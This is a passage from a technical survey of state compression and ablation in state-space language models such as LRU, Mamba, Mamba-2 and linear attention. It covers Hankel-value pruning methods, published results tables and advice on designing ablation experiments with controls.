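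*AIRE-Prune* argues that balancing destroys the diagonal structure that makes these layers fast. Forgione et al. and Ezoe and Sato restore that structure by diagonalizing the smaller layer after truncation.

### Training for a steep spectrum

Training can also make a layer easier to truncate. Forgione and colleagues modeled the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft on the ground. They trained three six-layer LRU models, with 100 states per layer, to predict the accelerations at three points from the force of a shaker on the right wing. One was trained with no penalty on its states, one with a penalty on the absolute values of its eigenvalues, and one with a penalty on the sum of its Hankel values. The penalties lowered the average fit from 84.2% to 83.2% and 83.4%.

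They then removed states by four methods. Two started from balanced coordinates, and two removed the fastest modes from the original coordinates. In each pair, one method set the removed states to zero and the other used singular perturbation, which sets them to the values at which they would settle. The table shows how many states per layer they could remove before the fit fell by 1%.

| Training penalty | Balanced, set to zero | Balanced, settled | Fastest modes, set to zero | Fastest modes, settled |
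|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 43 | 3 | 35 |
| Absolute eigenvalues | 56 | 73 | 0 | 91 |
| Sum of Hankel values | 89 | 91 | 18 | 76 |

The 0 and the 91 in the second row come from the same model. In a mode with an eigenvalue near zero, the effect of past inputs decays almost at once, but the mode still passes the current input to the output. Setting the mode to zero removes that contribution, whereas singular perturbation adds it to the direct path $Dx_t$. An experimenter who ablates such a mode may see a large effect and wrongly conclude that the mode stores information.

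Larger models confirm that the Hankel penalty works. Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, add the sum of all Hankel values in all $L$ layers to the training loss:

$$\mathcal R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^{(\ell)}.$$

Schwerdtner and colleagues prove that the sum of the Hankel singular values is smooth even where two values cross, so gradient descent can be used on it. A single value has no derivative at a crossing. They build $A$ from 2×2 rotation matrices, each multiplied by a factor below 1, so that computing the Gramians takes time proportional to the square of the state size instead of the cube.

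After training, they apply balanced truncation to each layer and diagonalize the result. Every layer keeps the same share of its Hankel sum, so layers with steeper spectra lose more states. The next table gives test accuracies in percent, without retraining. The model receives images one pixel at a time, and in the two Path tasks it must decide whether a line connects two points.

| Task | States per layer | Penalty, 80% removed | No penalty, 80% removed | LAST, 80% removed | Penalty, 90% removed |
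|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale CIFAR-10 | 384 | 81.4 | 21.1 | 17.4 | 51.1 |
| MNIST | 128 | 98.9 | 11.1 | 62.4 | 87.0 |
| Film reviews | 192 | 87.0 | 51.3 | 80.3 | 86.4 |
| Path | 256 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Path-X | 256 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 52.0 |

On the first three tasks, classifiers trained with the penalty worked, while those trained without it were at chance or much less accurate. On Path-X, accuracy was still 87.7% with 60% of the states removed, but near chance with 80% removed. The penalty barely changed the spectrum on Path, where it also helped least. The comparison with LAST is less exact, because Schwerdtner and colleagues read LAST's accuracies from published graphs, and LAST's CIFAR and review models processed each sequence in both directions.

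A layer with a low Hankel sum can still have a large effect on the model's output. In the F-16 model, a small feedforward network follows each LRU. Dividing $C$ and $D$ by 10 and multiplying that network's first-layer weights by 10 divides every Hankel value by 10 but leaves the model's output unchanged. The relative sizes of a layer's Hankel values are therefore more informative than their absolute sizes, and values from two layers are not directly comparable.

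The penalty also has to be applied during training. Changing the coordinates of a trained layer cannot make its spectrum steeper, so the method does not help with an existing model.

### Truncation during training

Chahine and colleagues' method, CompreSSM, truncates the network during training, normally in four cuts within the first 10%, while the learning rate is still rising. This is safe only if directions with small Hankel values stay unimportant. Their continuity result limits how far a value can move in one update, but it does not guarantee that those directions will stay unimportant over a whole training run. In their LRUs, the order of the values settled early and the small ones seldom grew.

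The next table compares networks truncated in this way with networks that had the smaller state size from the start. Each accuracy is a percentage averaged over the best three runs.

| Task | Full size | Accuracy | Reduced size | Truncated in training | Small from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 384 | 86.5 | 57 | 84.4 | 78.2 |
| MNIST | 256 | 97.3 | 13 | 95.9 | 92.6 |
| ListOps (nested arithmetic) | 256 | 49.7 | 82 | 51.8 | 46.3 |
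| Citation links between papers | 256 | 87.3 | 84 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| Film reviews | 192 | 84.7 | 95 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| Pathfinder (connected points) | 256 | 98.3 | 35 | 96.6 | 97.3 |

Networks that started large and were then truncated did better than networks that started small on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The advantage was less consistent on ListOps, where the truncated networks did slightly worse at 110 states. On the last three tasks, accuracy depended little on state size, so there was almost nothing to gain from starting large.

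In a control experiment on MNIST, Chahine and colleagues tested whether the Hankel order matters. They reduced 256 states to 32 in four cuts, removing the states with the smallest Hankel values, random states, or the states with the largest values. Removing the smallest hardly affected accuracy. Random removal caused visible drops, but the networks recovered to slightly higher accuracy than networks that had 32 states throughout. Removing the largest did damage that the remaining 90% of training could not repair. The order therefore identifies directions that this network needs, even though the surrounding layers can adapt.

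They also report that a Hankel penalty slowed training about sixteenfold and gave 95.8% on MNIST at 28 states, compared with 96.9% for CompreSSM. That comparison may understate how well the penalty can perform. They set its weight to 0.1 and attribute this value to Forgione and colleagues, who report 0.01.

### From one layer's error to the model's output

The truncation bound is twice the sum of the discarded Hankel values times $\|x\|$, which grows with the length of the sequence. Dividing it by the square root of the number of steps gives a bound on the root-mean-square error per step. The F-16 model normalizes the 50 components of each layer's input, so if each has a variance of about 1, the input at one step has a typical norm of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$. If the discarded values sum to 0.01, the root-mean-square error in the LRU's output is then at most about 0.14 per step.

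Later layers can enlarge that error. A mode with $\lambda = 0.99$ and weights of 1 in the next layer turns a constant error of 0.01 into an error of 1. Normalization can also enlarge it, because it divides by the standard deviation of its input, and if that standard deviation is 0.01, small differences can grow a hundredfold.

Gwak and colleagues derive a bound for a whole stack of layers, in which the gains of all layers multiply. Suppose six layers each have a gain of 10, and the experimenter deletes a mode with a gain of 0.01 from one of them. The bound then allows the final output to change by

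$$\frac{0.01}{10}\times 10^6 = 1{,}000$$

times the size of the input. LAST needs only the ratio $0.01/10$ to rank modes, so the huge product does no harm there, but as a guarantee the bound is useless. Its formula also covers only linear systems and activation functions, without the normalization and skip connections of the F-16 model.

*A Deep State-Space Model Compression Method using Upper Bound on Output Error* (2025) likewise uses a bound on the error in the final output to divide a fixed number of states among the layers, and favors keeping more of them in the early layers. It recommends choosing the final division by performance on validation data. An experimenter who wants to know whether a discarded direction affects a model's answers should also run the complete model with the truncated layer on validation data. Accuracy alone is a coarse measure, because the logits can change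 considerably without changing which class scores highest.

Bounds of this kind do not cover a vector that the experimenter adds to the state. In the two-mode layer above, the discarded direction is roughly $(0.52, 0.85)$. If the experimenter adds 10 times this vector while all inputs are zero, the squared changes in the layer's output sum to about 28. The truncation bound for zero input is zero, so here too the experimenter needs $W_o$.

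### An averaged system for Mamba

Mamba's matrices change with every token, so it has no single pair of Gramians. In principle, one could look for fixed matrices that satisfy the Lyapunov equations as inequalities for every possible input. Chahine and colleagues consider this too expensive, and such matrices may not exist. They replace each channel with an average system instead:

1. Run the model on sample inputs and average the step size, write vector and read vector.
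2. Compute Gramians and Hankel values for the resulting fixed system, and choose how many coordinates to keep.
3. Store the change of coordinates $T$ and its inverse.
4. At every later token, apply them to the current write and read vectors, and compute only the coordinates to be kept.

The real layer therefore still responds to its input, but the choice of coordinates depends on a system that never runs. Opposite effects can also cancel, as they do in averages of unsquared Jacobians. A state whose read weight is 1 for half the tokens and −1 for the other half gets a Hankel value of zero.

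On film reviews, CompreSSM reduced Mamba from 128 states per channel to about 12, with competitive accuracy and roughly four times faster training. But removing random directions worked about as well, though results varied more between runs. Chahine and colleagues attribute this to a handful of directions holding most of the Hankel sum. That explanation is unconvincing, because 12 randomly chosen directions would usually miss most of that handful. A better explanation is their observation that accuracy hardly depended on state size in this setup, and on CIFAR-10 was stable from 128 states down to 8. The experiment, which comes from a single study, therefore cannot show whether the averaged Hankel values identify the directions that Mamba uses.

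## Selective state-space models, 2025 to 2026

Opposite effects can cancel in the averaged system that Chahine and colleagues built for Mamba. Two methods for Mamba-2, GHOST (February 2026) and BASS (October 2026), prevent this by squaring the model's read and write quantities before averaging them. Both use Mamba-2's simplification that every part of the state within one recurrence decays at the same rate.

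### A different Gramian for every text

Each Mamba-2 layer contains several parallel recurrences, or heads. The hidden state of a head is a matrix $H_t$ with one row per channel and one column for each of $N = 128$ modes:

$$H_t = a_tH_{t-1} + u_tB_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_tC_t + D\,u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ holds the channels' inputs, $B_t$ is the write vector, $C_t$ is the read vector, and the decay $a_t$ is a single number between 0 and 1. All four depend on the input, while $D$ is fixed and bypasses the state. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, *GHOST* gives the total state size across all layers as about 100 megabytes, which the computer must load and store for every generated token. Most research on Mamba-2's state therefore aims to shrink it.

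Adding $\delta$ to one row of the state changes that channel's output $k$ steps later by $a_{t+1}\cdots a_{t+k}\,C_{t+k}^\top\delta$. The Gramians at step $t$ are therefore

$$W_o(t) = \sum_{k\ge0}(a_{t+1}\cdots a_{t+k})^2\,C_{t+k}C_{t+k}^\top, \qquad W_c(t) = \sum_{j\le t}(a_{j+1}\cdots a_t)^2\,B_jB_j^\top.$$

The controllability and observability Gramians both contain vectors that change with the text, so no fixed matrix can replace them. Suppose a head has two modes and a constant decay factor of 0.9. The observability Gramian $W_o$ is $\operatorname{diag}(5.26, 0)$ on a text that makes the head read only mode 1, and $\operatorname{diag}(0, 5.26)$ on a text that makes it read only mode 2. If a text raises the decay factor to 0.99, the 5.26 becomes 50.3.

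The decay is always positive, so it changes only the size of a perturbation's effect and never reduces it to zero. A perturbation therefore has no effect on the layer's output for a given text exactly when it is perpendicular to the current read vector and every later one. Over all possible texts, the unobservable subspace contains only the directions perpendicular to every read vector the layer can produce. A trained layer probably has no such directions, so it is more useful to ask how strongly the layer reads each direction of the state.

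### Scoring one mode at a time

*GHOST* gives each mode $i$ a score based on

$$S_i^2 \propto \sum_t\sum_p (H_{t,p,i})^2\,(C_{t,i})^2,$$

where $p$ runs over the channels of all heads that share the read vector, and $t$ over the steps of the calibration texts. The squared state stands in for controllability and the squared read vector for observability. A full observability score would also include every future step. *GHOST* leaves those steps out to avoid a backward pass, arguing that the decay makes their contribution shrink exponentially. With a decay of 0.99, however, the current step accounts for only 2% of the sum $1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots$, so the omission can be large.

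This matters less for pruning than for a single ablation. The product $H_{t,p,i}C_{t,i}$ equals mode $i$'s contribution to the output at step $t$. Permanently deleting the mode produces squared errors in the layer's output that add up to the sum above, including the delayed effects of early writes. In a single ablation, however, the mode may hold a value that affects later outputs while its current read weight is zero. Its score at that step is then zero, even though ablating it there would destroy the value.

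The score also measures each mode separately, so it doesn't account for how the effects of deleting several modes at once can cancel or reinforce each other. Bhattacharya's matrix for Mamba-1 includes these interactions.

*GHOST* compares the score with the sizes of the weights that produce the read and write vectors. Across the 6,144 modes of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it finds no positive correlation between weight size and measured activity. Some modes with small weights are very active, and some with large weights are almost inactive. The table shows the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after modes are removed in several different orders. The full model's perplexity is 13.17.

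| Modes removed in order of | 10% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 427.7 | 29.3 | 40.0 | 69.5 |
| Chance | 13.5 | 17.8 | 30.1 | 64.2 |
| Squared read vector | 13.4 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 33.1 |
| Squared state | 13.3 | 14.6 | 16.7 | 2,158 |
| Product of both (GHOST) | 13.2 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 25.1 |

Ranking modes by weight size did worse than chance at every level of pruning, so small weights don't justify expecting a null result. Ranking by the squared state alone did nearly as well as ranking by the product until 90% of the modes were removed. Halving the state with GHOST raised perplexity by between 3.2 points in the smallest model (130 million parameters) and 0.7 points in the largest (2.7 billion).

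### Rotating the state before cutting it

GHOST can only keep or delete the modes that the model happens to have, even though the directions that matter may be combinations of them. BASS removes this restriction. Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, run the model over four calibration texts of 1,024 tokens and compute two full matrices for each layer:

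$$\widehat W_c = \frac1T\sum_t B_tB_t^\top, \qquad \widehat W_o = \frac1T\sum_t C_tC_t^\top.$$

These formulas leave out the decay. A constant decay would multiply every direction's score by the same factor, so omitting it would not change the ranking. But when the decay varies, omitting it means that a write that lasts 500 tokens counts no more than one that the next few tokens erase.

BASS then proceeds as follows:

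1. Factor the matrices as $\widehat W_c = L_cL_c^\top$ and $\widehat W_o = L_oL_o^\top$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $L_o^\top L_c = U\Sigma V^\top$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains the estimated Hankel singular values.
3. Take the first $r$ columns of $L_cV$ and turn them into perpendicular vectors of length 1 with the same span. These form the matrix $Q$.
4. Replace the state, write vector and read vector with $H_tQ$, $Q^\top B_t$ and $Q^\top C_t$.

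Step 4 works because a single number commutes with every matrix. Multiplying the update by $Q$ gives

$$H_tQ = a_t\,(H_{t-1}Q) + u_t\,(Q^\top B_t)^\top,$$

which is again a Mamba-2 recurrence, with $r$ modes instead of 128. If $r = 128$, then $QQ^\top = I$ and the outputs are the same as before. Shang and colleagues confirmed that the full rotation left perplexity unchanged. In Mamba-1, where each mode has its own decay, the same rotation would mix the modes. Rotating $\operatorname{diag}(0.9, 0.5)$ by 45 degrees gives

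$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.7\end{pmatrix},$$

so the layer would lose the diagonal form that makes it fast.

Cutting the state to $r < 128$ modes amounts to ablating every direction perpendicular to $Q$ at every step. This differs from Moore's truncation, which uses separate maps for writing and reading. Suppose a two-mode head always reads with $C = (1, 1)$ and writes with $(2, 0)$ half the time and $(0, 1)$ otherwise. Only the sum of the modes reaches the output, so Moore's truncation to one mode is exact. BASS instead keeps the direction $(4, 1)$. For inputs of 1, the two kinds of write should add 2 and 1 to the output, but the truncated head adds 2.35 and 0.29. Mamba-2 could use Moore's two maps without extra computation because its scalar decay commutes with any matrix.

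Pooling the texts causes another error. Suppose the model writes to a mode only when processing code and reads from that mode only when processing prose. The averages for writing and reading are then both positive, so BASS gives the mode a positive Hankel value, even though the model never does both in a text that is purely code or purely prose. GHOST multiplies the state by the read vector at each step, so it would give this mode a score of zero.

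### A running mean that hides the rest

Shang and colleagues also measured the effective rank of each head's state in five Mamba-2 models. They used the participation ratio of the state's squared singular values, which Kao and colleagues applied to prospective potency. The median ranged from 1.16 to 1.33 across the models, and the leading direction accounted for 87% to 93% of the state's squared norm. This direction lies close to the layer's average write vector, with a median cosine of 0.88 to 0.95, so the state is mostly a running mean of the layer's inputs.

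Individual write vectors vary much more, with a cosine of only about 0.5 between consecutive ones. Both can be true if, for example, each write vector is the sum of a constant part and an independent random part of equal length, perpendicular on average. Two such vectors have a cosine of about 0.5. With a constant input of 1 and a decay of 0.9, the constant parts add up to 10 times their length, while the random parts partly cancel and reach about 2.3 times theirs. The constant part then holds 95% of the squared state.

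The output depends on about ten times as many directions as the state's effective rank. Using principal components to find the important parts of the state would mostly recover the running mean and could miss the small components that distinguish remembered items. Single modes do not isolate those components either. The best 64 of the 128 original modes cover only 69% to 72% of the 64-dimensional subspace that BASS keeps, compared with 55% for a random subspace.

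The individual directions in that subspace are unreliable. When Shang and colleagues repeated the estimate with other calibration texts, the mean squared cosine between the 64-dimensional subspaces was 0.76 to 0.91, well above the 0.50 expected by chance, but individual principal angles reached 90 degrees. The whole subspace is therefore a better target for an intervention than any one of its axes.

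### Giving each layer its own budget

The number of useful directions varies much more between layers than between heads of the same layer. A few early and middle layers contain heads with effective ranks up to 12.8, while most layers are close to 1. Shang and colleagues therefore let the rank $r_\ell$ differ by layer. Their allocation rule, SPAR, minimizes

$$\sum_\ell\sum_{i>r_\ell}\big(\sigma_i^{(\ell)}\big)^2$$

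for a fixed total rank, by repeatedly giving one more mode to the layer with the largest discarded Hankel value. The rule compares Hankel values from different layers, although, as in the F-16 model, a layer's overall scale can change them with little effect on the model's output. In Mamba-2, a normalization step after each recurrence removes that scale.

The table shows averages over the five models. Recall is the success rate at repeating a five-digit number planted in a 512-token context, as a share of the full model's rate.

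| Method | Perplexity added, half the state | Recall kept | Perplexity added, a quarter of the state | Recall kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST, published code | 1.6 | 67% | 111 | 1% |
| GHOST's type of score, new code | 1.5 | – | 19.2 | – |
| BASS, equal ranks | 0.8 | 69% | 3.0 | 5% |
| BASS with SPAR | 0.3 | 97% | 1.3 | 77% |

The 111-point gap overstates the difference between the criteria. Two of the five models account for almost all of it, and a new implementation that selects the modes of all layers jointly reduced it to 19.2 points. The comparison is steadier at half the state, where changing the coordinates improves the result by about 0.7 points and dividing the modes unevenly among the layers improves it by another 0.5.

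Most of the gain from changing coordinates does not depend on balancing. When Shang and colleagues halved the state of the 130-million-parameter model, perplexity rose by 7.2% with BASS and by 7.4% with the strongest eigenvectors of $\widehat W_c$ alone. It rose by 12.5% with GHOST and by 79% with a random rotation. When they kept a quarter of the state, BASS did better than either Gramian alone in all four models they tested.

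Perplexity is a poor predictor of recall. Compressing one layer at a time to 8 modes showed that the smallest model's ability to repeat the planted number depends almost entirely on three of its 24 layers. Shang and colleagues then fixed the total retained state at a quarter of the original and varied only how much of it those three layers received.

| Modes in the three layers | Perplexity | Recall of the number |
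|---|---|---|
| 32 each, as in every layer | 31.6 | 0% |
| 64 each | 29.2 | 8% |
| 96 each | 28.6 | 43% |
| 112 each | 28.7 | 52% |
| 98, 80 and 69 (SPAR) | 28.1 | 43% |
| SPAR's ranks shuffled among all layers | 29.9 to 38.4 | 0% |

The allocations with 64 and 112 modes differ by 2% in perplexity but sixfold in recall. A comparison based only on perplexity could miss how much the choice matters, because the model needs the recalled number at only a few tokens, and losing it barely changes an average over ordinary text.

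A layer whose state seems expendable in one test of memory can be essential in another. In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage using the wider context. In the smallest model, the most sensitive layers for LAMBADA were 20 and 19, whereas those for the planted number were 4, 10 and 14. Reserving modes for the LAMBADA layers reduced the average loss on LAMBADA from 24.8 to 11.2 percentage points with a quarter of the state kept. It also lowered the recall kept on the planted number from 77% to 56%.

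The increase in perplexity also depends on the length of the text. With equal ranks and a quarter of the state, the smallest model's perplexity rose by 4.6% on 16-token texts but by 33% on 2,048-token texts. When Shang and colleagues estimated the Gramians on the evaluation text itself, halving the state raised perplexity by 3.5% instead of 7.2%, so part of the retained subspace is specific to the calibration text.

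BASS and GHOST both measure effects on one layer's own output, although GHOST updates each layer's inputs after pruning the layers before it. Neither score accounts for later layers that ignore or amplify a change. The evidence for BASS comes from a single preprint, and both methods have results only for models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. *GHOST* reports a perplexity of 13.94 for a gradient-based method on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but Shang and colleagues obtained 539 when they reran the code. They suspect that the published run had removed nothing.

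### Choosing channels in linear attention

Linear attention is closely related to Mamba-2. In its simplest form, the state is $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_tk_t^\top$ and the output is $S_tq_t$, so the key $k_t$ is the write vector and the query $q_t$ is the read vector. After $t$ tokens, the state has rank at most $t$. Ten tokens into a text, a layer with 128 key channels therefore has at least 118 independent directions in which the state is exactly zero. Setting the state to zero along any of these directions has no effect, even if the model would use the same direction later.

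Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, studied why states remain low-rank after many tokens and whether trained models can work without part of them. They define effective rank as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. This measure is lower than the participation ratio, so the two are not interchangeable. A state with 93% of its energy in one direction has an effective rank of 1.08 by their definition.

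A low effective rank can also make the readout fragile. Nazari and Rusch prove that if a state's effective rank is 1% of its maximum, the worst-case relative error in the output is at least ten times the relative error in the query. This worst case occurs when the query points along the state's weakest direction and the error along its strongest, so the bound does not describe typical queries.

DeltaNet, a variant of linear attention, erases old content before writing:

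$$S_t = S_{t-1}(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top) + \beta_tv_tk_t^\top.$$

If $\beta_t = 1$ and the key has length 1, the next token removes the whole component of a perturbation along that token's key, so a perturbation in that direction can disappear before any query reads it. Because of this erasing step, stretching the coordinates, as balancing does, generally does not give another DeltaNet layer, although rotating the keys and queries does.

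Rotation causes a practical problem because these models pass each key and query channel through its own short convolution. A rotation would mix the channels and separate them from their filters. BASS avoids this in Mamba-2 by applying $Q$ after the convolution at every token, which requires extra computation. Nazari and Rusch instead delete whole channels, so the remaining weights need no change. One of their methods chooses channels with a rank-revealing QR decomposition, which favors keys that are far from being linear combinations of each other.

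Nazari and Rusch could often remove about half of the key and query channels with a modest loss in language modeling performance, even before retraining. Their tests included recurrent models of 370 million to 7 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 9B, a hybrid that also has some ordinary attention layers. The hybrid kept its ability to retrieve information from long texts, whereas the purely recurrent models had difficulty. Nazari and Rusch suggest that the hybrid's attention layers may provide another way to access earlier tokens. If so, finding that ablating a hybrid's recurrent state has no effect would show only that the state does not hold the only copy of the information.

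### A controllability score for tokens

The Gramians above rank directions in the state. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, rank tokens instead. Their Influence Score adds up how strongly a layer's input at step $k$ affects all its outputs from that step on:

$$I_k = \sum_{j\ge k}\big\|C_j^\top A_j\cdots A_{k+1}B_k\big\|,$$

where $A_j$ contains the decays of Mamba-1's modes. They applied it to one model with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. The average score was higher in the larger models, and 6 to 11 times as high in the last third of the layers as in the first third. Typing errors in the prompt raised it by 6% in the smallest model, while perturbed prompts lowered it by 2% to 7% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on filtered text. Mabrok and Zafari interpret the lower scores as robustness to noise.

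The printed algorithm computes a slightly different quantity. It uses the write vector before the layer multiplies it by the step size, so a token that the layer barely stores can score as high as one that it stores strongly. It also takes absolute values before summing over the modes, so opposite effects cannot cancel.

The results on position are hard to interpret too. An earlier token's score sums over more later outputs, which by itself tends to give the prompt higher scores than the generated text. Mabrok and Zafari also recommend putting important instructions at the end of a prompt, because such prompts had higher average scores (282 against 254 in one model). But these averages cover all tokens of differently worded prompts, so they do not isolate the instruction. None of the six experiments compares a token's score with how much altering that token changes the model's output, so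 the score remains untested as a predictor of null results.

### Steering through activations and states

Steering experiments test interventions directly. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a bottleneck in Mamba-130M and chose layer 20, where a statistic of parameter use peaked. They divided the activations of that layer's recurrent block into 768 "subspaces", as many as the model's activation vector has components. They selected the 668 whose values varied most, set each to zero, and measured the loss in next-token accuracy. They then multiplied 435 of them by 5 and another 155 by 2.

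Multiplying a component $c$ by 5 adds $4c$ to it, so the
size of the change depends on the component's existing value. The intervention cannot reveal a dormant direction, because a component that is zero stays zero. It also changed 590 of the 768 components, so the target was far from a narrow bottleneck.

Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, but one of their controls casts doubt on their explanation for it. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Mamba scored 72.5% both unsteered and with the chosen components amplified. Amplifying random components lowered the score to 67.0%, and applying the method to neighboring layers lowered it to between 59.0% and 69.0%. The chosen intervention therefore did less harm than the alternatives but produced no gain in this control, although the paper elsewhere reports its largest improvement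 for Mamba on IFEval.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) changed the recurrent state itself in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, the published version of the study in which they made RWKV write a story in French. For each of seven behaviors, such as sycophancy and refusal, they used pairs of multiple-choice answers, one that showed the behavior and one that did not. They computed the difference between the average states for the two kinds of answer and added a multiple of it to the state of Mamba 2.8b or RWKV-v5 7b. They did the same with the residual stream.

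Editing the residual stream and editing the state could each change the models' answers. Doing both had a slightly larger effect than doing one alone, but a smaller effect than the two added together. Paulo and colleagues suggest that editing the residual stream already changes the state, so a further change to the state adds little. That overlap alone cannot explain the result, because in a linear layer the effects of an input change and a state change add exactly, even when the input change also alters the state. Some nonlinearity must limit the combined effect. It may lie in Mamba's input-dependent read and write vectors, in later layers, or in the output measure, which was the probability of an answer and so could not exceed 1.

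In their story experiments, they added the state vector once, before the reply began, whereas residual-stream steering adds its vector at every generated token. A single change fades as the state decays, but it may still influence the text indirectly. Once the model has written a few French words, those words become inputs that favor more French. Feeding both copies the same tokens, as in the perturbation procedure, would show how long the effect lasts in the state itself.

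## What an ablation without effect shows

When an ablation leaves the output unchanged, the ablated direction may play no role in the model, but there are other explanations. The table gives a test for each. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recover information from the state.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The state had almost nothing along the direction | Measure the removed component, $v^\top h$, at the step of the ablation |
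| No later computation reads the direction | Add a vector along it and watch the output |
| The experimenter stopped watching too early | Continue until the ablated and intact copies have identical hidden states |
| The input that would reveal the change never came | Run other continuations, including ones chosen to reveal it |
| Other directions carry the same content, or the model rebuilds it | Train a new probe on the ablated state, remove the whole subspace, and repeat the ablation at later steps |
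| The output measure was too coarse | Record logits instead of accuracy, and test the ability that should suffer |

An ablation can have no effect for several reasons at once. In the four-mode layer, ablating mode 4 has no effect both because the mode is at zero and because the output does not depend on it. A coarse measure can also miss a large effect. For example, two ways of compressing the state in Mamba-2 differed by 2% in perplexity but sixfold in recall.

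### The smallest effect a test can detect

Suppose an ablation removes a component of length 2 along a unit vector $v$ with $v^\top W_o v = 0.0001$. The square root of the summed squared output change is then

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top W_o\,\delta} = \sqrt{2^2\times 0.0001} = 0.02.$$

If the test cannot distinguish output changes below 0.05 from noise, the ablation will show no effect, even though the direction does affect the output. The removed component would need a length of 5 to change the output by 0.05.

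The same calculation shows how much a null result rules out. If the removed component has length 2, a null result implies only that $v^\top W_o v$ is below $(0.05/2)^2 = 0.000625$. If the component has length 0.1, the limit is $(0.05/0.1)^2 = 0.25$, which excludes very little.

The experimenter can often lower the noise floor by comparing two copies of the model on the same tokens. A model with no random elements gives the same output every time it runs on the same inputs, so only rounding error limits the comparison. Letting the model sample its own next tokens adds noise, as does comparing average scores on different texts. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise slowly, since lowering the floor from 0.05 to 0.02 takes about six times as many runs.

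Accuracy is much less sensitive to small changes in the output. If the outputs are logits, a total change of 0.02 can alter the model's answer only when the two largest logits were within about 0.03 of each other.

### A design with a prediction and controls

1. Estimate $W_o$ on one set of sequences. On another set, measure the component to be removed and compute the predicted effect. If it is below the noise floor, make the test more sensitive before running it.
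2. Run a sham intervention that removes the component and puts it back. Any remaining difference in the output is noise.
3. At the same step, add a vector of the same length along a direction that is known to affect the output, such as the leading eigenvector of $W_o$. If its eigenvalue is 1, a vector of length 2 should change the output by 2.
4. Ablate the chosen direction.
5. Remove components of the same length along random directions. If the experiment ablates a subspace, use random subspaces of the same dimension as well.

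If the known direction in step 3 has no effect either, something is wrong with the experiment. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes one such fault. The software for Mamba returns a block's output and the residual stream separately, before the output has been added to the stream. The stored stream differs from the correct vector by 31% of its length in the middle of the model and by over 90% at either end. An experimenter could therefore find a direction in one vector and remove it from the other.

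If changing the known direction affects the output, but the ablation has no effect despite a predicted change of 0.5, the estimate of $W_o$ does not hold for these inputs or for a change of this size. If the predicted change was close to zero, the null result supports the prediction.

The choice of random controls can change the conclusion. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, suppressed selected channels in a Mamba-1 model and selected heads in a Mamba-2 model, each with nearly 3 billion parameters. Before suppression, both models retrieved a planted item from a 1,024-token context in all 30 trials. Afterward, both failed in all 30. Suppressing one random set of the same size instead caused no failures. When Jiang and Zhang suppressed other units that were about as active as the selected ones, Mamba-2 still succeeded every time but Mamba-1 failed every time, so the effect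 in Mamba-1 was not specific to the selected channels.

### One direction or a whole subspace

A common way to test whether a model uses some information is to train a probe for it, delete the probe's direction and measure the model's accuracy. Jiang's two-coordinate example shows why this test can fail. Let the state be $(y, y)$, and let the probe use the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe recovers $y$ perfectly. If the model's output depends only on the second coordinate, the deletion does not change it.

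If a linear readout uses both copies, deleting one changes the output. Suppose each coordinate holds $y$, which is 1 or −1, and the output is their sum. Deleting one coordinate halves the output from ±2 to ±1. The sign stays the same, so accuracy does not change until the experimenter deletes both. When there is a spare copy, an ablation can therefore change the logits without changing accuracy.

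Jiang trained four-layer transformers, Mamba models, LSTMs and GRUs to track whether a binary string contains an odd number of ones (parity), to combine permutations of three objects, and to track how deeply brackets are nested. The ablations changed the 128-component residual stream after a layer, not the recurrent state. After Jiang deleted one probe direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 trained networks.

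Jiang then repeatedly fitted a probe and deleted its direction until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions were gone. The table shows the results for parity. The losses are shares of the accuracy above chance, averaged over four training runs.

| Network | Directions deleted | Accuracy of a new probe (chance is 50%) | Loss after deletion | Loss after deleting a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
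| Transformer | 96 | 66% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Mamba | 72 | 51% | 46% | 0% |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% | 97% | 0% |
| LSTM | 100 | 86% | 97% | 0% |
| GRU | 100 | 65% | 78% | 2.4% |

According to the main text, deleting a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9% on the parity and permutation tasks. This conflicts with an appendix, which lists losses of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on parity. The difference between the effects of deleting one direction and deleting the whole subspace may therefore be smaller than Jiang claims.

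The large losses on parity are also weaker evidence about the model's internal computation than they seem. Almost all of these deletions were made after the last layer, where only a normalization step and the output head remain. If the head is linear, it is nearly a linear probe, so deleting everything a linear probe can use almost has to make the model fail. The LSTM failed even though a new probe could still recover parity 86% of the time, because the LSTM's head was fixed and could not switch to the remaining directions.

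In one Mamba run, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to chance but did not hurt the model's performance. Jiang takes this to mean that the model solves the task without linearly readable information at that layer. With a linear head, the probe more likely missed something the head could use.

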